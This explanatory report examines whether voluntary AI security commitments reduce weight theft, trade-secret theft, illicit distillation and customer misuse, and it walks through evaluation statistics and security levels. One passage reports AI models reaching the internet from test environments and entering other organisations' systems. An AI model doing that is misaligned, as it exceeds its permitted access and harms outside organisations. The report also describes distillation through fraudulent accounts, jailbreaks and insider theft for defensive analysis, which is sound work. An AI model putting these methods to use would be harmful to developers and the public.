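# Evaluating whether voluntary AI security practices reduce theft or misuse

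## What AI labs have promised on security, and what counts as theft or misuse

Voluntary AI security practices are measures that AI companies adopt, without being legally required to, to prevent theft of their models and keep customers from using them for harm. Since July 2023 the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, have promised such measures in public documents, usually with a government convening or co-signing. The promises range from rules on who may open a file to tests of whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon. It is hard to establish whether these measures have made theft or misuse rarer, partly because nobody can observe the thefts they prevented, and partly because the documents promise different things about different harms.

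### Signing, carrying out, and having an effect

A code is a written set of practices that companies sign or choose to follow. Discussions of codes tend to conflate signing the code, carrying out its measures, and the effect of those measures. For example, a company might sign a code that requires it to restrict access to its most valuable files. Signing happens on a single date and comes with a press release. Carrying out the measure takes longer, because someone has to decide who needs the files, remove everyone else's access, and keep the list current as staff come and go. The effect is the number of thefts the restriction prevents, which could be zero if the only people who want to steal the files still have access.

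A company can sign a voluntary security code and do little. It can also take many measures it never promised, since a file that is very expensive to produce is worth protecting whether or not a government asks. A security measure can therefore work even when the code has no effect. For example, strict access rules might prevent several thefts a year at a company that would have adopted the same rules without the code.

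### Three kinds of theft, and misuse

People in the field use "theft" for several acts that need different defences, and misuse by customers is a separate problem. Three of the cases in this part are invented to define the terms, and the distillation case comes from a company's published account.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, so stealing them means stealing the model. Anyone who copies the weight files can run the model on other computers, where the developer cannot close the user's account or filter what passes between the user and the model. In a hypothetical case, an engineer with access to an unreleased model copies its weights to a private drive and gives the drive to a foreign intelligence service. Companies defend against such theft by giving few people access to the files, watching those people for suspicious behaviour, and keeping the weights on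 machines that make it hard to transfer large files out.

Code and trade secrets are the know-how behind a model, including training software, methods for preparing data, and notes on failed experiments. If a researcher downloads all of this in the week before she joins a rival, the rival doesn't get a working model. It still has to pay for the computing power to train one, but it skips much of the trial and error. The defences resemble those for weights, which a lab can keep away from most of its staff. But many engineers need the code every day, so the lab has to rely more on logging and on noticing odd downloads.

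Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and most of it is legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation becomes illicit when it violates the provider's terms. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers had done this, generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 150,000 by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 13 million by MiniMax. According to the company, the labs used commercial resellers, which spread traffic over large networks of accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the labs "with high confidence", based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from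 partners. These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations.

Securing a model's weights does nothing to stop illicit distillation, because the distiller never takes them. The distiller receives the same answers as any paying customer, and the wrongdoing is in lying about who is asking and in how the answers are used afterwards. Cases are hard to count because each provider's terms of service define what is illicit. A company that tightens its terms can turn existing customers into thieves without any change in their behaviour. Companies respond to illicit distillation with stricter identity checks, software that detects coordinated or repetitive traffic, limits on how fast each customer can query a model, and warnings to other labs.

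Misuse is when people use a model for harm that its provider forbids, such as fraud, hacking or weapons work. For example, a customer with a valid account might have a chatbot write thousands of messages posing as a bank and send them to pensioners, without stealing anything from the AI company. To counter misuse, the company trains its model to refuse, filters requests and answers, and closes accounts. Before release it also red-teams its own system, attacking it to find weaknesses before others do, and it may pay outsiders who report jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards.

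The four harms contribute to one another. Someone with stolen weights can misuse the model without any of those filters, and Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A practice that stops one theft may therefore prevent misuse that would never have appeared in the company's own account logs.

Incidents in which an AI model itself gains unauthorised access, with no thief or ill-intentioned customer involved, fall outside all four. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four such cases, in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into other organisations' systems. Companies have since made promises about this behaviour, but a fall in such incidents would not be evidence about theft or misuse.

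### The codes

The first of the codes came out of a White House meeting in July 2023. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, in the AGORA archive of AI governance documents, lists the seven companies that President Biden convened: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. More companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in 2024.

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contain eight promises, two of them under the heading of security. One addresses theft by committing companies to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". According to the explanatory text, companies will limit access to people whose jobs require it, set up an insider threat detection programme that matches the protection of their most valuable trade secrets, and store and use the weights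 in an "appropriately secure environment". The other security promise is to offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses. Two promises under the heading of safety address misuse. Companies will red-team for dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and share information with other companies and governments about attempts to get round safeguards.

Two features of this text limit what anyone could measure. "Invest" is a promise about effort, so a company could keep it fully and still lose its weights. Also, where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to models more powerful overall than the company's most advanced model at the time. Read literally, the promise to protect weights did not cover the models that the companies were already selling in July 2023.

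In May 2024 the UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. "Frontier" here means models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen organisations: the seven that met at the White House in July 2023, and Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The list in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) grew on 7 February 2025.

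On theft, the Seoul signatories repeated the White House sentence about weights almost word for word and promised to explain how they would apply "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". Their promises on misuse went further. They agreed to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse, to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and details of weight security could easily qualify.

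Not every company that promised at Seoul to publish a safety policy had done so by December 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts four more signatories since Seoul and lists twelve companies that had published a policy by that date. The list includes ten of the original sixteen signatories but not IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai. All twelve policies contain safeguards against misuse of a released model, and all but Naver's contain measures to secure weights. These counts cover only written plans. Scoring exercises, discussed in a separate section, assess how well labs follow their plans.

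The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025, sets out thirteen principles that any developer or operator of an AI system may follow. It lists no signatories. The government intends it as the basis for a global standard at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. Each provision is either a requirement ("shall") or a recommendation ("should"), but the requirements apply only to organisations that have chosen to follow the code.

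The UK code has only a brief provision on model weights. Where they could be confidential, "Developers shall put proportionate protections in place". The code comes closer to addressing distillation than the White House or Seoul texts do. A developer that offers an API, the interface through which other programs send requests to a model, shall apply controls against attacks that come through it, such as limiting the rate of access to hinder reverse engineering. Developers should also check that a model's outputs do not let users reconstruct its non-public parts. Operators shall log what users and systems do, and should analyse the logs for anomalies and breaches. The code has little on customers who want to commit fraud or build weapons, beyond a recommendation to tell users which uses the provider prohibits. It also has no signatories, so an evaluator cannot look up which companies follow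 it or when they began.

Information sharing has its own agreement. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a subcommittee hearing in June 2026 that it had six members, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta. The agreement is sometimes placed in 2026, but the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives March 2025 as the date on which the members signed it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out what members may exchange:

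- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them, with details of the people and methods involved;
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged material in these categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and that it planned a trial with companies outside the Forum. It did not report how many attacks the exchange had stopped. Two months later, the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect illicit distillation. OpenAI confirmed its involvement; Google, Anthropic and the Forum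 declined to comment. The same sources said the exchange was limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed them to share.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the last phrase being Trump's preferred term for AI. Elon Musk signed for xAI and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, for his company. The other four were the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia: Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to set up:

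1. Internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of the company's models, in training and in use, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and to ensure that the models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. (Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its developers intend.)
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes any problems.
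3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether those same controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Press summaries of the accord mention cyber, biological and chemical risks but not model theft. The wording of the four layers also contains no reference to weights, theft, trade secrets or distillation. The phrase "areas like cybersecurity" refers to risks that a company monitors its models for, alongside chemical threats, so it covers theft only on a generous reading. The external auditor checks the controls over the models' behaviour and is not asked to inspect how the company guards its files. Theft could still be added later, since The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump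 and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a further undertaking by the companies to meet and "establish standards and best practices". Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

Six weeks afterwards, on 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Of these, only Anthropic and OpenAI had also signed the September accord. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a focus on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also committed to sharing information, reporting incidents and setting up early warning systems. The declaration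 has no clause on the theft of weights, though a theft might qualify as one of the "serious cyber and AI control incidents" that the signatories want to share timely information about.

The promises cover the four harms unevenly. Every document has something on misuse, but companies have promised the least about trade secrets, where they arguably have the strongest commercial reason to act without being asked.

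| Document | Model weights | Code and trade secrets | Distillation | Misuse by customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Access limits, insider threat programme, secure storage, for unreleased weights | None | None | Red-teaming, bounties, sharing of attempts to get round safeguards |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Security controls for unreleased weights | None | None | Risk assessments, thresholds, a promise to halt above them |
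| UK code, 2025 | "Proportionate protections" for confidential weights | General requirement to secure assets | Controls on API access, checks against reverse engineering | Notice of prohibited uses, logging |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | Warnings about attempts at unauthorised access | No separate category | Three members share warnings, according to press reports | Exchange of jailbreaks and of findings on dangerous capabilities |
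| White House accord, September 2026 | None | None | None | Controls and audits on cyber, biological and chemical capabilities |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | None | None | None | Common evaluations, incident reporting |

### What would have happened otherwise

To judge whether a practice works, an evaluator needs the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the company had not adopted the practice. Suppose burglars break into a shop six times in one year. The owner then fits an alarm, the town puts up street lights the same month, and the next year burglars break in twice. If they would have broken in three times with the lights and no alarm, then the alarm accounts for only one of the four fewer burglaries, and the lights account for the other three.

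The street lights are a confounder, something other than the practice that affects the number of incidents and arrives at about the same time. The calculation the owner wants is

incidents prevented = incidents without the practice − incidents with the practice,

which gives 3 − 2 = 1. The naive comparison of the two years gives 6 − 2 = 4. The trouble is that the 3 belongs to a year that never took place. The owner can only estimate it, perhaps from a similar shop in the same street that has the lights and no alarm.

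A shopkeeper knows about every broken window, but an AI lab may never learn that someone has copied its weights. The number of incidents with a security practice in place is therefore uncertain, as is the number there would have been without it. People also disagree about how far thefts and misuse can be counted at all.

An evaluator also has to define "without the practice." All six companies that signed the September 2026 accord were already on METR's December 2025 list, with written measures for securing weights and preventing misuse. Comparing the accord with no safeguards at all would therefore credit it with years of earlier work. The fair comparison is with what the six companies would have done anyway, which requires knowing what each was doing on 28 September.

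Evaluating a voluntary practice means estimating how many thefts or misuses would have happened without it over the same period, with everything else unchanged. There are four broad views on how to do this. Some analysts would count recorded incidents before and after companies adopt a practice, ideally comparing them with companies that did not. Others think real incidents are too rare or too well hidden for that, and would have testers attack the defences and measure how often they succeed. A third group would first check whether labs do what they promised, because a measure nobody carries out cannot prevent anything. Sceptics expect little from any voluntary code without penalties, because a company can drop a burdensome promise as soon as a competitor gains on it.

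## The case for counting incidents before and after

Companies adopt security measures to reduce losses, so economists, criminologists and programme evaluators would judge a measure by whether losses fell, and they regard other evidence as a substitute. A lab can keep every promise and still have its weights stolen. Its defences can withstand every tester it hires and then fail because a thief bribes an employee. Testers and auditors look for the dangers they have thought of, while a count of incidents also includes those nobody expected. A government can also compare a drop in the count, such as "twenty fewer thefts a year", with the cost of a measure.

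Researchers have applied this standard to harms that are hard to count. Many victims of crime never report it, and criminologists call the unreported cases the "dark figure". They use reported crime anyway, because evaluating a policy depends more on the change in crime than on the total. If a company notices half of its incidents both before and after it adopts a practice, its recorded incidents fall by the same percentage as its real ones. A later section covers whether AI labs notice a steady share of thefts.

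### From a simple comparison to a fair one

In an invented example, a group of AI companies signs a security code. Together they record 40 incidents in the year before signing and 30 in the year after, a fall of 25%.

As with the shop's alarm and the street lights, something other than the code may account for part of the fall. Companies may also be more likely to sign after an unusually bad year, and a better year tends to follow even if nobody intervenes, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The same doubt applies to the fall in distillation that Anthropic has reported, which is discussed in its own section.

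Suppose that over the same year, incidents at companies that did not sign the code rose from 20 to 25, perhaps because attack tools improved. Whatever caused the rise presumably affected the signatories too. Their incidents would then have risen without the code, so the simple before-and-after comparison understates what the code achieved.

Difference-in-differences is the method that corrects for this. It takes the change among the companies that adopted the practice and subtracts the change among comparable companies that did not:

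effect = (signatories after − signatories before) − (non-signatories after − non-signatories before)

effect = (30 − 40) − (25 − 20) = −15

By this calculation the code prevented 15 incidents. But the signatories had twice as many incidents to begin with, so whatever added 5 incidents to the smaller group might have added 10 to the larger one. Evaluators who think in percentages divide instead of subtracting:

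relative effect = (30 ÷ 40) ÷ (25 ÷ 20) = 0.75 ÷ 1.25 = 0.60

If the signatories' 40 incidents had grown by a quarter, as the non-signatories' did, the signatories would have had 50. They had 30, which is 40% fewer, so by this estimate the code prevented 20 incidents. With subtraction, the expected number is 45 instead of 50, which is why the two estimates differ.

Both versions assume parallel trends, meaning that without the practice, adopters' incidents would have changed by the same number as non-adopters' (for the subtraction) or by the same percentage (for the division). The two groups can have very different numbers of incidents. Evaluators can't check the assumption directly because they can't observe what would have happened to the adopters without the practice, so they look at earlier years. If both groups' incidents rose and fell together for five years before the code, it is more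 plausible that they would have continued to do so without it.

A good record in earlier years does not rule out a shock that hits only one group in the year of signing. The true effect of the code is larger than 40% if the signatories released much better models that year and attracted more thieves, and smaller if the non-signatories did. The estimate is also wrong if the code pushed attackers from the signatories to the non-signatories, because the code would then have caused some of the 5 extra incidents.

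AI companies that did not sign a voluntary agreement can also make a poor comparison group, because they may already have many of the same safeguards. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the White House accord of September 2026, but both had already published policies with safeguards for model weights and against misuse. An evaluator who compared them with the signatories would tend to find little difference even if the safeguards worked well.

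### How much of the fall could be luck

Even with parallel trends, the 40% could owe a lot to chance. The usual starting point is to treat incidents as Poisson counts, which means that they happen independently of one another at some average rate. A company group that averages 30 incidents a year will often have 25 or 36. Statisticians work out the uncertainty on the logarithm of the ratio, where each of the four counts contributes one divided by itself:

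logarithm of the ratio = ln(0.60) = −0.511

standard error = √(1/40 + 1/30 + 1/20 + 1/25) = √0.148 = 0.385

95% interval = −0.511 ± 1.96 × 0.385 = −1.266 to 0.244

Converting back from logarithms gives ratios of 0.28 and 1.28. The interval therefore runs from a 72% fall to a 28% rise.

These data are too thin to show whether the code prevented almost three quarters of incidents, did nothing, or was even followed by some increase in incidents. It would still be a mistake to report that "the code had no effect", since 40% is the best single estimate.

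Correcting for a bad year also makes the estimate less precise. The simple 25% fall uses only two counts, and its interval runs from a 53% fall to a 20% rise. Adding the non-signatories removes a bias but brings in two more uncertain counts, the smallest in the example. With the same proportions, the corrected interval would exclude "no effect" only if the four counts totaled at least about 250 incidents instead of 115. With a fifth as many incidents, so that signatories go from 8 to 6 and non-signatories from 4 to 5, the interval runs roughly from an 89% fall to a tripling. Real incidents are probably even less informative, because one group of attackers may hit several labs in a single campaign, and the formula treats each hit as separate evidence.

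### Breach disclosure laws and identity theft

The method can find small effects when there is enough data, as a study of US state laws shows. In 2003, states began to require firms to notify people whose personal information had been stolen or exposed. Lawmakers hoped that customers would protect themselves and that embarrassed firms would improve their security. By the end of 2009, 45 states had such a law. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to compare states with and without such a law.

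They divided the years 2002 to 2009 into sixteen half-years, which gave 800 observations for 50 states. Their model extends difference-in-differences to many groups and dates:

ln(identity theft reports) = b × (law in force) + state effect + half-year effect + other factors

The state effect accounts for whatever always makes one state worse than another, such as having more cities. The half-year effect accounts for whatever affects the whole country at once, such as a new scam. The other factors include income, unemployment, population, reports of other kinds of fraud, and laws that let people freeze their credit records. The remaining term, b, is the average difference a disclosure law made.

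Romanosky and colleagues' first analysis, covering 2002 to 2007, found an average fall of just 2%, according to the security writer Bruce Schneier in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. A later pre-publication version of their paper estimated a fall of 5.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. The published estimate is 6.1%, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016).

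The result also depends on the form of the model. When the authors used the number of thefts per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm, the estimated fall was about 4% and only marginally significant. They detected some effect about a year after adoption, but none at six months or at eighteen months and beyond. Stricter laws did no better than lenient ones, which is odd if the laws reduced the thefts.

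The study measured identity theft complaints because the FTC collected these in the same way in every state. It did not use the number of reported breaches, because a law that forces firms to report breaches raises that number, which would have made the laws look harmful. Publicity about the laws might still have led more victims to complain, so the study also measured how often two newspapers in each state used the phrase "identity theft". Allowing for this did not change the result.

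This lesson applies directly to AI labs. Under several of the codes, companies promise to share information about attacks or report incidents, and a company that keeps such a promise will record more incidents than before. An evaluator therefore needs a measure of harm that the code does not alter, ideally one that someone outside the lab collects. Outsiders such as banks or rival labs might have some data on distillation or fraud, but it is harder to think of anyone who would have data on stolen weights.

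The study also shows how measuring a narrow practice against a broad harm can understate the practice's effect. Corporate breaches caused at most about 30% of identity thefts with a known cause, so even a law that prevented every breach could have removed only a minority of complaints. If that 30% applied to all complaints, a 5.7% fall in the total would be a fall of about 19% in the thefts the law could reach. Counting all AI incidents together would similarly understate the effect of a practice that protects only model weights.

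The timing of the state laws also helped. If states had passed laws in response to bad years for identity theft, a later fall might have been regression to the mean. The study found no sign that states with more identity theft adopted laws earlier or moved bills through faster. Legislative timetables made the adoption dates more or less random. AI companies choose when to sign commitments, and often sign in the same week at the same event, which leaves far less to compare. Adoption at different dates also causes problems, which a later section discusses.

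Researchers still disagree about whether data breach notification laws work, a question *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls "far from settled". Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, argues that scholars have wrongly treated the laws as all alike, when they differ in who must be told, who can sue and how likely harm must be before a firm has to give notice. He uses FTC reports since 2000 and synthetic control, which compares each adopting state with a weighted mix of other states. This method might suit AI labs, since no single company resembles OpenAI but a mixture might come closer. It would still need a reasonable number of labs that hadn't adopted the practice being studied.

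The most discouraging difference is the amount of data. Even the roughly 1.9 million complaints in the study were not enough to show whether the laws cut identity theft by 2% or by nearly 10%.

### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials, a UK government certificate launched in 2014, is closer to a voluntary code than disclosure laws, which are compulsory. An organisation earns it by having five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, defences against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an outside body checks the organisation's self-assessment, and a higher level adds independent testing. Organisations choose whether to apply, but the government requires the certificate for some of its contracts, and 35% of the holders in a later survey gave this as their main reason for first getting it.

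The consultancy Pye Tait carried out the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to estimate what difference the scheme had made. It compared certified and uncertified organisations at a single point in time, rather than surveying organisations before certification and again at least a year later, because this was faster and the scheme had already been running for years. Between October and December 2023, it surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. It also interviewed 33 of the holders.

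This design has the "after" figures in the formula above but not the "before" figures. If certified organisations look safer, the certificate may have made them safer, or safer organisations may have applied for it. The evaluators adjusted the uncertified sample for size and nation but could not match organisations in more detail. They also relied on certification bodies to pass the survey link to certificate holders, and some may not have done so. Only 6% of the uncertified organisations that the evaluators phoned took part.

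The evaluators asked organisations about their confidence and behaviour instead of measuring successful attacks, reasoning that attacks may be infrequent and that organisations may be unwilling to disclose them. Among certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But organisations that had never held the certificate reported similarly high understanding and confidence, which the evaluators put down partly to overconfidence. When asked whether incidents had fallen since they began using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, 8% of holders said yes and 57% said it was too difficult to gauge.

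Certificate holders also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls without the certificate. If they are right, the scheme itself adds little, just as a code adds little when the lab signing it already guards its weights.

The strongest evidence about losses comes from insurance claims, because certification can include cyber insurance. DSIT cites a National Cyber Security Centre figure showing that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified organisations with the same policy. *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*, published by IASME, the company that runs the scheme, later put the difference at 92%. A minister used that figure in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* to argue that "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security.

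Comparing holders of the same policy improves on a survey, since both groups can claim for the same things. But the 80% gap in claims between certified and uncertified organisations doesn't prove that the scheme prevents losses, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose, as an invented example, that the certified organisations were already making half as many claims as the others before certification. The ratio of their claims to the others' would then have fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, a drop of 60%. Earlier differences could explain the whole gap only if the certified organisations had already been making 80% fewer claims. That seems unlikely, so the scheme probably does prevent some losses, but the 80% figure doesn't show how much.

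IASME also quotes St James's Place, a wealth management firm that requires the higher certificate across its network of advisers and reports "around 80% reduction in cyber security incidents". This figure has the opposite gap, because it compares incidents before and after but has no comparison group.

AI companies could copy some of this. A certificate has a start date and an expiry date, and an outside body checks it, so an evaluator can tell who had the practice and when, which a signature on a code does not show. The protection itself transfers less well, because Cyber Essentials defends against unsophisticated attacks and does not address advanced, targeted ones, such as a foreign intelligence service trying to steal a model's weights. The group of AI companies is also much smaller. Six signed the September accord, while 31,294 organisations held the certificate in early 2024.

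### What insurers' data can and cannot show

Unlike most evaluators, insurers have records of losses from many firms that had a financial reason to report them. Without that incentive, companies often don't report losses. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, cite a survey in which 71% of cybersecurity leaders said they might not report a data breach.

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compares such records with clients' answers to a long questionnaire about their own security. The records are claims and notices of possible claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each security measure, the paper divides the probability of an incident among organisations without the measure by the probability among those with it. A ratio above 1 means that organisations with the measure were less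 likely to have an incident.

The highest ratio, 5.58, was for software that automatically enforces secure settings across an organisation's systems. However, 96% of the organisations had this software, so the comparison group is the 4% that did not. An organisation that skips something almost everyone else does has probably neglected a good deal more. Marsh McLennan considered each measure in isolation, so the effects of that wider neglect raise the ratio for whichever measure it analysed.

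The lower ratios show the same problem in the opposite direction. Organisations that required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, for all administrator accounts had a ratio of 0.85, meaning they had slightly more incidents than those that did not. The extra check is unlikely to have helped attackers. The result could be due to chance, or organisations that attackers target more heavily may adopt the check sooner. Organisations that used the check for remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data together had a ratio of 1.44.

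In Marsh McLennan's follow-up, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), planning how to respond to a breach was among the measures most closely linked to fewer breach-related claims. Such a plan is mostly used after a breach has happened. Rehearsing it may reveal weaknesses that the organisation then fixes, but a simpler explanation for at least part of the link is that organisations that rehearse for breaches are also careful in other ways, which can be mistaken for an effect of the plan.

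Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, warn that simple statistical relationships produce spurious results about security. They propose a causal model that separates how secure a firm is from how exposed it is to attack. Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, pooled findings from studies and industry reports. They found that reducing the number of systems an attacker can reach was consistently the most effective measure, followed by installing security updates quickly. This agreement is reassuring, but the sources could also agree because they share a bias.

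Pain and Romanosky, writing for an association of insurers, concede that most underwriters still struggle to tell clients' risks apart because they see little of the clients' internal security. Much of the evidence in their paper that insurance improves security comes from case studies and from surveys by companies that sell security products. In one survey, 76% of respondents said they had invested more in their defences to qualify for cover, but this measures spending, not losses.

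Data on this scale will not exist for AI labs. The insurer Coalition draws on data from more than 100,000 policyholders, and Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) puts its 2025 claims rate at 1.54%, or more than 1,500 claims in a year. At that rate, the sixteen original Seoul signatories would together make about one claim every four years. AI labs are more tempting targets than the average policyholder, but their rate would have to be hundreds of times higher to produce the 250 incidents needed in the invented example.

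Misuse and distillation give evaluators more to count, since Anthropic alone linked about 24,000 accounts to three distillation campaigns. Evaluators would have to decide whether to count these as three incidents or 24,000. The Poisson formula gives a very wide interval for three and a misleadingly narrow one for 24,000.

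## The case for testing the defences instead

Because there are few incidents to study, security engineers can attack a defence themselves and record how often they get past it. A lab can hire people to attempt a thousand attacks in a month, and it will know which ones worked. Supporters of this approach argue that the attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked, is better evidence about a security practice than any list of past incidents.

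Testers can also run the same attacks on the same model with a safeguard on and then off. This shows what difference the safeguard makes, a comparison that incident data never contain. They can do this before the model goes on sale, when a failure costs the lab a bounty payment but harms nobody.

### Attempts, success rates and losses

Engineers break the risk into three numbers and multiply them:

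expected loss = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

In an invented example, fraudsters try 10,000 times in a year to make a chatbot write scam messages. One attempt in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs victims $5,000 on average, so the expected loss is 10,000 × 0.01 × $5,000 = $500,000. The company then installs a filter that lets through only one attempt in a thousand, which would cut the loss to $50,000 if the number of attempts stayed the same. But if chatbots become more popular with fraudsters that year and attempts rise to 100,000, the loss is $500,000 again. Someone counting incidents would find 100 successful frauds in each year and might conclude that the filter was useless, although there would have been 1,000 without it. Testing the filter would have shown the tenfold improvement straight away.

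Tests measure only the chance that an attempt succeeds. The number of attempts depends on how many people want what the model can do, and sometimes on the defence itself, since some attackers give up on a hard target. A provider's logs can show some of these attempts. In July 2026 OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users in two days, all trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI said the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate, so outsiders can't tell how much the users extracted.

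The loss per success is the hardest of the three to estimate. Dangerous instructions may do no harm if the person who extracts them cannot follow them, but they could kill thousands of people if that person can. A low success rate therefore does not guarantee a low expected loss.

### RAND's five security levels

For the theft of model weights, the chance of success depends heavily on who is attacking. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues made this the basis of *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for RAND, a US research organisation. They defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a lab at that level could be expected to stop:

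1. Amateurs, such as a hobbyist with little money and a few days to spare.
2. Professional hackers who look for easy targets and put moderate effort into any one of them.
3. Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as an employee who already has some access.
4. Routine operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, which are mostly arms of states.
5. Operations to which the most capable of those organisations give top priority.

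*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, summarises the report's method. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report, which lists 38 ways to steal weights and estimates how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. A lab can use these estimates to judge which attackers its measures would stop. Strong passwords and prompt software updates might stop a hobbyist, but an intelligence service can get around them by recruiting a member of staff.

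No lab appears to have published confirmation from an outside body that it has reached any of the five levels. One obstacle is that an inspector would have little to check a lab against. Irregular calls the report's benchmarks for each level preliminary, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for the top level, is only a first revision.

Testing a security level by attacking the defences is also difficult. A lab can hire a team with roughly the skills and budget of a criminal gang, but not one that matches the attackers *SL5 Standard for AI Security* expects at level 5, who have state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. A claim to have reached the top level would therefore rest mostly on expert judgement about the design of the defences. Auditors can check that the required controls exist, but that is a different kind of evidence, covered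 in its own section.

In July 2026 RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the scheme to the know-how behind AI models, identifying 44 ways to steal it and proposing five matching levels. Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it sits in code, documents and people's heads, and a thief can pick some of it up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Testers would find it hard to simulate such leaks, and harder to say how often they happen.

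The argument for testing starts from the fact that thefts are rare and hidden, but the best public tests cover misuse and distillation, which anyone with an ordinary account can attempt. Three sets of results are detailed enough to judge.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

A classifier here is an additional AI model that reads what passes between a user and the main model and blocks anything that looks dangerous. To train its classifiers, Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which it calls a constitution, and had a model generate thousands of examples of each. One classifier checks the user's request. Another scores the answer word by word as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic tested this system, first with people and then with automated attacks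 on a later version.

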